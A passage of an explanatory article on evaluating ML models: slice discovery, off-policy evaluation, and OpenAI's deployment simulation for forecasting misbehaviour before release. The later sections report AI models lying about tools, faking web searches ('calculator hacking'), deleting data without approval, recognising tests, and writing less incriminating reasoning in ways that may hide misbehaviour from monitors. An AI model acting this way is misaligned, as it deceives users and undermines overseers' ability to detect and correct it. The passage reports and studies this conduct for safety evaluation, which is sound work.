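The first part raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for small size. The weight α sets the balance between them. SliceLine reports the slices with the highest scores, as long as they score above zero and contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 cases.

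The hypothetical airline's model made 125 errors on 2,500 messages, an overall error rate of 5%. It misrouted 30 of the 100 Spanish messages. Suppose it also misrouted 70 of the 1,000 messages longer than 100 words. With α at 0.95, the scores are:

Long messages: 0.95 × (7/5 − 1) − 0.05 × (2,500/1,000 − 1) = 0.31

Spanish messages: 0.95 × (30/5 − 1) − 0.05 × (2,500/100 − 1) = 3.55

| Slice | Error rate | Score at α = 0.95 | Score at α = 0.80 |
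|---|---|---|---|
| Long messages | 7% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Spanish messages | 30% | 3.55 | −0.80 |

With α at 0.80, SliceLine would report the long messages and leave out the Spanish ones, which are a much more serious problem. A team should therefore try several values. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two parts as balanced when α is 0.5, and their algorithm uses this as its default, but no slice can then score above zero. At that value the formula simplifies to:

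score = 0.5 × (all cases / cases in slice) × (slice's share of all errors − 1)

A slice's share of the errors cannot exceed 1, so the score is never positive.

SliceLine can search a large table without examining every slice. Adding a condition to a slice can remove rows but never add any, so a narrower slice cannot have more cases or more errors than the broader slice that contains it. If only 30 messages are in Spanish and came from a phone, that slice is below the minimum of 32, so SliceLine skips every narrower slice within it. It also skips slices that could not score highly enough to make the list, however their errors were distributed. These shortcuts never discard a slice that belongs on the list, so SliceLine always finds the highest-scoring slices if it has time to finish. Apache, which publishes open-source software, offers a free version. For very large datasets, it is faster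 to check the most promising slices first. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) divided such a search among many computers and found most of the problem slices after inspecting a small fraction of the possible slices.

### Why nobody can promise to check every subgroup

Checking one attribute at a time is not enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that approves only black men and white women. If the population is evenly divided by race and sex, the model approves half of each sex and half of each race, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

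The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, so 30 attributes give more than a billion. The main obstacle is the computation needed to search them all. Collecting enough data is less of a problem, because the number of cases needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels about as well as possible when no rule predicts them perfectly. The two problems are connected because one can try to predict, from the attributes of people who should have received a "no", which of them wrongly received a "yes". A rule that does this better than chance identifies a group with an unusual false-positive rate. Conversely, any large group with an unusual rate provides such a rule.

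Computer scientists have strong reasons to believe that no fast method solves agnostic learning in every case, even when the rules are simple combinations of conditions. A fast audit that always finds a mistreated subgroup when there is one is therefore unlikely to exist. Even SliceLine could take impractically long on a table where its shortcuts eliminate few slices.

The result concerns the worst case, and real data are often easier. Ordinary learning algorithms regularly find good rules in practice, so they can often find mistreated groups too. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search a crime dataset for groups defined by 18 attributes. But if a quick search finds nothing, a team cannot conclude that its model treats every subgroup equally well.

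### Searching images and text

Images do not come with a table of properties, but testers can create one by labelling the images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to photographs of pedestrians, using properties such as a person's gender and how much of the body is hidden. This approach can find weaknesses only in combinations of the chosen properties.

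Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does not need a list of properties. It first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images have similar lists. The embeddings come from a model such as CLIP, trained on images paired with text, so phrases and images have comparable embeddings. For example, the embedding of "a bird in the sky" should be close to those of photographs of birds in the sky.

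Domino then groups the images with what the researchers call an error-aware mixture model. For an image with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, it calculates how well the image fits slice j:

fit = P(slice j) × P(z | slice j) × P(y | slice j)^γ × P(ŷ | slice j)^γ

The second factor favours slices whose images look alike. The last two favour slices whose images have the same right answer and the same prediction, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs that the model labelled healthy. If γ is zero, Domino groups images by appearance alone, and larger values give more weight to the kind of error. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the slices to fit the images as well as possible.

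Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and chooses the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the description of a slice of bird photographs might be just "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice a model failed on. They created these weaknesses in realistic ways, by making a kind of image rare, adding a misleading clue like the chest drain, or mislabelling some of the data. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs, its top description named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the weakness. A much simpler method, sorting the images by their true and predicted labels, was better than Domino at finding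 slices with misleading clues in these photographs.

Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses that the researchers had planted. They warn that tools like it could give developers "a false sense of security" and recommend using it alongside ordinary evaluations on representative, accurately labelled data.

Similar methods work for text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a way to find kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. The method groups words, each with its surrounding text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each group, then checks the label against examples. Some labels were still wrong, so the researchers rewrote them by hand or discarded the group.

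### Adding human labels, hypotheses and concepts

Newer methods use more information about what the errors have in common. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking a person questions during the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. An algorithm might then pick a similar mistake, such as GPT-5's answer that a traveller from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person decides whether the two errors belong to the same subgroup, and the algorithm uses the reply to choose the next case to ask about.

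The researchers tested this approach on online comments that people had already sorted into slices. They used representations from Llama 3.1 to identify comments marked with the reaction "disagree". Their best classifier was 85.8% accurate after a person had labelled 250 of the 12,504 comments (2%). Slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. For the reactions "disagree" and "sad", a simpler classifier barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Because the slices already existed, the experiment shows how much labelling a team needs to map a slice it suspects, but it doesn't show whether the team would discover one it had never considered.

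Another approach starts with possible explanations and then checks them against the data. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to object detectors, which are models that locate objects in photographs. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which can interpret images, scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. It confirmed that the detectors confused dumpsters with trucks, but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

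To evaluate GH-ESD, people spent 1,500 hours matching errors in photographs to slices that experts had defined. GH-ESD scored 0.73 on precision at 10, which is the share of a method's ten most typical examples of a slice that really belong to it. HiBug2, an earlier method that searches combinations of tags, scored 0.63. GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 conditions compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations. An automated grader judged 74% of GH-ESD's conditions relevant to a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's combinations.

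These results may not carry over fully to real use, because the researchers removed all benchmark errors that fell outside the known slices. The check for a trend is also fairly lenient. GH-ESD divides the objects into many overlapping score ranges and uses the steepest upward slope, which may be steep by chance. A stricter version that requires a statistically significant correlation worked about equally well.

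*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of errors inside the model. The method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named properties of an image, such as "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then use those predictions to choose a label. It groups a model's errors by the properties the model got wrong. In one test, a model added two handwritten digits, and CB-SLICE showed that the model was misreading some 3s on the right as 2s, which turned a total of 6 into 5.

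Across four datasets, CB-SLICE usually found known slices more accurately than Domino and other earlier methods. However, it works only on concept bottleneck models, which need training data labelled with all the relevant properties. For example, if nobody has labelled chest drains, CB-SLICE cannot identify them as the cause of a model's errors.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On a well-known set of bird photographs, Domino's precision at 10 was 1.00 in the GH-ESD paper and between 0.53 and 0.72 in the CB-SLICE paper. The models and data preparation differed between the papers, so a team choosing a method should compare the candidates on its own data.

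Testers of image-generating models can write new prompts instead of relying on a fixed dataset. *FailureAtlas* (2025) proposes varying the prompts systematically to isolate the smallest set of details that causes a failure.

### Do discovered slices lead people to the right conclusion?

A slice is useful only if someone can work out what its members have in common and whether the model really does worse on such cases. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer-science students with machine-learning experience could do this for a model that detects objects in photographs, including trains, giraffes and broccoli.

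Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images. Some sets were slices found by Domino, some came from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The students were not told which method had produced each set, and for each set they described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then collected images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on those images than on that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

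| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was small enough to be due to chance. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. A team that acted on a wrong description might collect data it did not need or delay a release unnecessarily.

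The students could not have identified the wrong descriptions by how well they fitted the images. For slices found by the two algorithms, descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. The students also often disagreed about the same images. Three students saw each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the algorithms' slices.

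The researchers checked the descriptions on images from the same collection that the algorithms had searched. They might have confirmed fewer descriptions with images from a new collection.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Choosing a slice because of its high error rate makes that rate misleading. Suppose the airline's model misroutes 5% of every kind of message, so no slice is really worse than any other. The airline divides 10,000 messages into 200 slices of 50 and looks for the worst. The average slice has 2.5 errors, but chance gives some slices more. The probability that a particular slice has seven or more is about 1.2%, so the probability that at least one does is:

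1 − (1 − 0.0118)²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

The airline will therefore probably find a slice with an error rate of 14% or more, even though the slice's true rate is 5%. If it tests another 50 messages of the same kind, it should expect two or three errors. Requiring a minimum slice size makes these flukes smaller but does not eliminate them.

The same bias affects slices on which the model really is worse. A slice with a true error rate of 12% is more likely to top the list if its test sample happens to contain unusually many errors, so when it does top the list, its measured rate will usually be higher than 12%.

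Algorithms that use errors to form slices add another bias, which Johnson and colleagues think explains many of the wrong descriptions in their study. Suppose 300 of the airline's messages mention a pet and the model misroutes 15 of them, its usual 5%. An algorithm looking for similar messages with many errors might put 12 of those 15 in a slice with 8 correctly routed messages about pets. Someone who saw 20 messages about pets with a 60% error rate would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with pets. In the extreme case, which Kearns and colleagues mention, the slice is everyone the model got wrong. Every imperfect model has such a group, so finding it provides no information about future cases.

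The remedy is to confirm each slice on data not used in the search. The airline can search one half of its labelled messages and keep the other half for checking. If exact conditions define a slice, as in Slice Finder or SliceLine, the airline applies the same conditions to the second half. If the slice is a group of similar messages, someone must first write a definition of it. The airline should then draw a random sample of all new messages that fit this definition, not just those that most resemble the original slice.

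Suppose the search finds that the model misrouted 15 of 50 messages about musical instruments, or 30%. In a random sample of 200 new messages about instruments, it misroutes 24, or 12%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The weakness is real, because even the bottom of that range is above 5%, but the error rate is less than half what the search found. If the airline checks ten slices this way, it needs to correct for only ten comparisons, not the thousands made during the search.

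### Choosing which tests to rerun

Slices can also help a team decide which tests to run after changing a system. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that fixes software bugs, whose full test suite takes a lot of time and computing power to run. The method divides the suite into slices using records of how the agent worked on each task, such as how it moved between reading code, editing it and testing the result. It looks for slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either solved most of the tasks or failed most of them.

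After a change, CASPER runs a few tasks from each slice. A small statistical model uses the new records to estimate whether the agent has become more likely to fail, and CASPER ranks the slices by that estimate. The team can then run the remaining tests in the highest-ranked slices first.

To evaluate the ranking, the researchers compared results on the full suite before and after four changes. They took the Kimi and Claude results from a public leaderboard and ran the other versions themselves.

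| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The second prompt change raised the overall success rate by nearly 25 percentage points, but the agent did worse on a fifth of the slices. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because each slice contained only 5 to 19 tasks and was counted as worse if it had one more failure than before.

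For all four changes, CASPER ranked the slices that got worse higher than a random order did. A random order is easy to beat, but Muse and colleagues found no existing method to compare CASPER with. A team could also try ranking slices by how many of the sampled tasks newly fail, which would not require a statistical model or detailed records of the agent's work.

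## Trying a new model on recorded traffic

A test suite contains only cases that somebody wrote or collected. To find out how a candidate model would handle current user requests, a team can run it on production traffic while the current model continues to serve everyone, which is still a form of offline evaluation.

### Shadow runs and replay

In a shadow run, the system sends a copy of each live input to the candidate and records the output, but users see only the current model's output. In a replay, the team stores the inputs and runs the candidate on them later. Replays are easier to repeat, and the team can try several candidates on the same inputs. A shadow run also tests the surrounding system, including whether the candidate answers quickly enough at busy times and handles data that arrive late.

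A replay can accidentally use information recorded after the original request. If the hypothetical airline's model looks up a customer's booking, a replay a week later might retrieve a booking that staff have already refunded. The airline therefore needs to store what the model could have seen at the time. If the model is an agent, the airline must also block any real actions during the replay, or the customer might receive two refunds.

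Both methods reveal where two models disagree, which makes it cheap to compare their accuracy. When both models send a message to the same queue, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference:

difference in accuracy = share of messages in dispute × (share of disputes the new model gets right − share the old model gets right)

Suppose the models disagree on 1,500 of 50,000 messages, or 3%. Staff label a random 300 of these messages and find that the new model is right on 180, the old model on 90 and neither on 30. The new model is more accurate by 0.03 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If staff had drawn the 300 messages from all traffic, the models would have disagreed on only about nine. But labelling only the disagreements does not measure either model's overall accuracy, and it misses every error that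 both models make in the same way.

### Estimating how users would have responded

Replay works for sorting messages because the right queue does not depend on the model's choice, but it does not work for clicks, which depend on what the user saw. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that replay requires knowing every step between the change and the measured outcome. The designers of their example system, which places ads beside search results, know how it scores and prices ads but not how people decide to click.

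Off-policy evaluation gets round this by using outcomes already in the log. A policy is a rule for choosing what to show. If the old policy chose partly at random, it will sometimes have shown what the new policy would have shown. The inverse-propensity formula reweights the logged views to match the new policy:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) × sum over n views of [outcome × P_new / P_old]

P_old, called the propensity, is the chance that the old policy would show that user the option it did. P_new is the chance that the new policy would show that user the same option.

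Suppose the airline's help page shows one of two articles, A or B, and the log contains 1,000 views. The page showed B at random 10% of the time, which produced 100 views of B and 8 clicks. To estimate the click rate if the page always showed B, the airline gives each view of B a weight of 1/0.10 = 10 and each view of A a weight of zero:

(8 × 10) / 1,000 = 8%

Dividing 8 clicks by 100 views gives the same answer, but the formula can also evaluate other policies from the same log. If the 900 views of A produced 45 clicks, the estimate for showing each article half the time is:

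(8 × 0.5/0.1 + 45 × 0.5/0.9) / 1,000 = 6.5%

The weights are needed when the old policy showed B to some kinds of users more often than to others. Suppose 500 of the views came from phones and 500 from computers, and the page showed B to half of the phone users but only a tenth of the computer users. Phone users clicked on 30 of 250 views of B, and computer users on 2 of 50. Simple division gives 32/300, or 10.7%, which is too high because phone users clicked more and saw B more often. With the correct weights, the estimate is (30 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 1,000 = 8%, midway between the two groups' rates of 12% and 4%. For this correction, the airline has to record the propensity for every view.

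### Why rarely shown options give noisy estimates

If c is the true click rate for B, and e is the chance that the old policy shows it, the estimate for always showing B has this standard error:

standard error = √[(c/e − c²) / n]

For 1,000 views and a true click rate of 8%:

| Chance of showing B | Expected views of B | Effect of one click on the estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
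| 50% | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 100 | 1 point | 5.5 points |
| 1% | 10 | 10 points | 17.5 points |

In the airline's example, the 8% estimate therefore means little more than that the true rate is between 2% and 14%. If the old policy had a 1% chance of showing B, the estimate could only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so it could never equal the true rate. If the old policy never showed B, the log contains no information about B.

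A few very large weights can dominate the result, so Bottou and colleagues set any weight above a chosen limit to zero. This makes the estimate too low, but the average weight after this change can be used to calculate the largest possible shortfall. If the average is 0.95, the log adequately covers about 95% of what the new policy would show, so the true click rate could be up to 5 points higher, apart from sampling error. To narrow that 5-point range, the airline would have to show the options the old policy rarely showed more often. Collecting more views under the old policy would reduce the sampling error but do little to narrow the range.

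### Checks against live results at Yahoo and Bing

In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested a simpler version of the method on Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, the site chose the main article at random from a pool of about 20. The researchers kept only the logged visits in which the candidate policy would have chosen the same article. With K options, this keeps about one visit in K, so about 2 million of their 40 million visits remained. If visits are independent, the click rate among the kept visits is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's live click rate.

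The estimates closely matched the live click rates each day. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to count a visitor's repeated views of an article as one. Visitors served by the live policy often saw the same article repeatedly, which probably made them less likely to click, while those in the random group usually saw a different one each time.

Li and colleagues also compared algorithms that continued to learn from clicks. The live results in this comparison depended partly on editorial rules missing from the log, such as a requirement to show a certain article at a certain time. The ratio of offline to live click rates therefore varied from day to day, but it varied similarly for different algorithms. A plot of one algorithm's daily ratios against another's would have a slope of 1 if the rules affected both equally. The slope was 1.02 for two fairly simple algorithms and 1.11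 when one of the pair was more personalised. The offline method was therefore better at ranking algorithms than at predicting their exact click rates, and a small offline advantage might have disappeared in live use.

Bottou and colleagues tested their method on 22 million pages of Bing search results collected over five weeks. Bing randomly varied the thresholds that decide whether an ad appears in the main column or the sidebar. The researchers used these data to estimate the effect of lowering the thresholds, and their estimates closely matched measurements from a separate set of pages with thresholds about 18% lower. The confidence intervals widened sharply for changes outside the range that Bing had tried. The randomisation put slightly more ads in the main column but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

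These estimates assume that users and advertisers do not react to the change. To match that assumption, the researchers randomised individual page views instead of people, so nobody consistently experienced the new thresholds. The check therefore could not detect people gradually learning to ignore the ads. Bottou and colleagues recommend also tracking signs of satisfaction, such as human judges' ratings of ad relevance.

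### Simulating the release of a chatbot

Inverse-propensity weighting is impractical for most written replies. The old chatbot will almost never have written exactly what the candidate would write, so hardly any of the logged outcomes apply. A team can instead have the candidate write new replies to old conversations and use a grader to judge them. Replay then works again, because the team measures the grader's verdict instead of the user's reaction.

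OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. **Write new replies.** Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
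3. **Look for new problems.** Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. **Make forecasts.** Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for the release.
5. **Check the forecasts.** After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates.

The researchers studied four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from ChatGPT users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those.

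They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to be working in the background. The rates include the graders' errors, but the forecasts and the later measurements used the same graders.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were "outcome-blinded", meaning that the researchers fixed them before seeing the results, but some were made after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made deployment simulation look less impressive.

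### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table compares some of the forecasts with the rates measured before and after GPT-5.4's release, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
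| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had performed a search. The simulation forecast a large fall in the rate of this behaviour, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

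The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 cases, across three releases, in which the rate of a type of harmful content changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. The other nine came from releases whose outcomes were already known.

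The difficult prompts gave wrong predictions in six cases. In three of these, no model had failed any of the prompts about extremism, so the test could not predict a change. Only the simulation was right in five cases, and there were no cases where only the difficult prompts were right. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the simulation's advantage is likely but not certain. The advantage disappeared for smaller changes, where the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

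The researchers also compared the forecast rates with a simple assumption, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p against K flagged replies out of N:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate. The simulation had a lower loss than the simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower. Common behaviours have more influence on the loss, and the simulation would have had the lower average without its poor forecast for fabricated facts.

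In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation's forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change. That is encouraging because a team most needs a warning when rates change. But the team cannot know beforehand which categories will change that much, and the simulation was more accurate in only 3 of the other 9. A sensible team would compare the forecast with the previous rate and investigate large differences.

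The simulation did better when compared with rates estimated from the difficult prompts, with a lower loss in 6 of 9 categories. The difference in average loss was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

The researchers have had little chance to test the audit for new problems, because they knew of only one significant new misbehaviour in these releases, calculator hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. A test they ran after the release showed that the audit would have found it beforehand.

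### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

actual rate / forecast = (rerun rate / forecast) × (actual rate / rerun rate)

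The forecast and the rerun use the same model and software but different conversations, so the first ratio measures the effect of changes in traffic. The rerun and real use involve the same traffic, so the second ratio measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces real conditions. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the rerun gives 20 and the actual rate is 15, the ratios are 2 and 0.75, which multiply to 1.5. Using old conversations halves the forecast, but the simulation's conditions raise it by a third, so the errors partly cancel.

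For GPT-5.4, flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software. They have since fixed the problem.

Before releasing a new model, a team can check its simulation by running the current model on that model's own recorded conversations, for which the team already knows the real rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. OpenAI then compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's. The ratio between them would still be correct if the simulation halved both models' rates.

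In making this improvement, OpenAI changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. A team that wants a record of how accurate its forecasts are should keep the old version of its simulation running until it has compared that version's forecasts with the outcomes.

In a typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week during one model's release than between one release and the next. This suggests that a team should use its most recent conversations, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the variation.

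### Can models recognise a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of each conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test. They also checked whether the original model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and whether it mentioned grading or oversight more generally.

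| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating | SWE-Bench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

Across all the standard tests, the separate copy identified 98.9% to 100% of records as tests. It usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

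The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about one during the task. The other two rows come closer to measuring the latter, but they miss anything the model does not write down. The simulation also tested an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. Even so, the gap between 5% and nearly 100% is strong evidence that using real conversations removes most of the clues that the model is being tested.

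### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this by simulating GPT-5.5 on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4.

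The imitation was much more realistic when the language model could use four sources of information:

- the record of the original task, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
- network services that it could read but not change

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this same judge for eight rounds, so another judge might identify the simulated version more often. In OpenAI's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol, that model was the judge and chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

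The record of the original task is least useful when the new agent takes a different approach. Tool responses may therefore be least realistic in the cases where a team most needs to know what the new agent would do.

Some evidence suggests that the forecasts are still useful. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model, though it published no exact comparison.

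OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests in the card also found Astra better behaved. But Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders have used to identify misbehaviour. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to detect.

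### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers cannot usually see a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to earlier ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

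Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That could help an outsider decide what to investigate, but on its own it would be weak evidence that one model was safer than another.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate very common problems from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations took place long before that model existed.

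WildChat performed worst on six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, for which Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight categories that includes these six, so the two figures must use different calculations. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

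Outsiders also cannot see the full written reasoning of most commercial models. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average prediction error for misaligned conduct from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but predictions about one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, became much worse.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk situations, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. Using an older OpenAI model as the grader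 barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out a shared bias towards OpenAI's models.

### Rare failures, new traffic and users' reactions

OpenAI says that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including even one case:

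1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

By the rule of three, a team would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this. The airline could include every conversation that mentions a medical emergency and one in 50 of the others, then count each of those others 50 times when it calculates the overall rate. It would need fewer conversations to find rare failures this way, but only if it guesses correctly where they occur. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is still necessary to find the other failures.

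Past conversations also become less representative when a product changes. If the airline lets its chatbot issue refunds, people may start using it to attempt fraud. Few old conversations will contain such attempts, and giving those few more weight would make the forecast noisy, as it does with rarely shown options. Williams and colleagues studied fairly similar releases, so their results do not show how well the method would predict the effects of such a change.

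Finally, the method simulates only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour in single replies. The airline also wants to know whether its customers get what they need. If the candidate asks for a booking reference that the old chatbot never requested, the log does not show whether the customer would have found it, sent the wrong number or given up. A language model could play the customer, but it might be more patient and better organised than a real traveller stranded at an airport.

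## Randomised experiments on live users

An A/B test can show how customers respond to a new chatbot, which a log of old conversations cannot. Users in the control arm keep the current model, and users in the treatment arm get the new one.

### Why random assignment shows cause and effect

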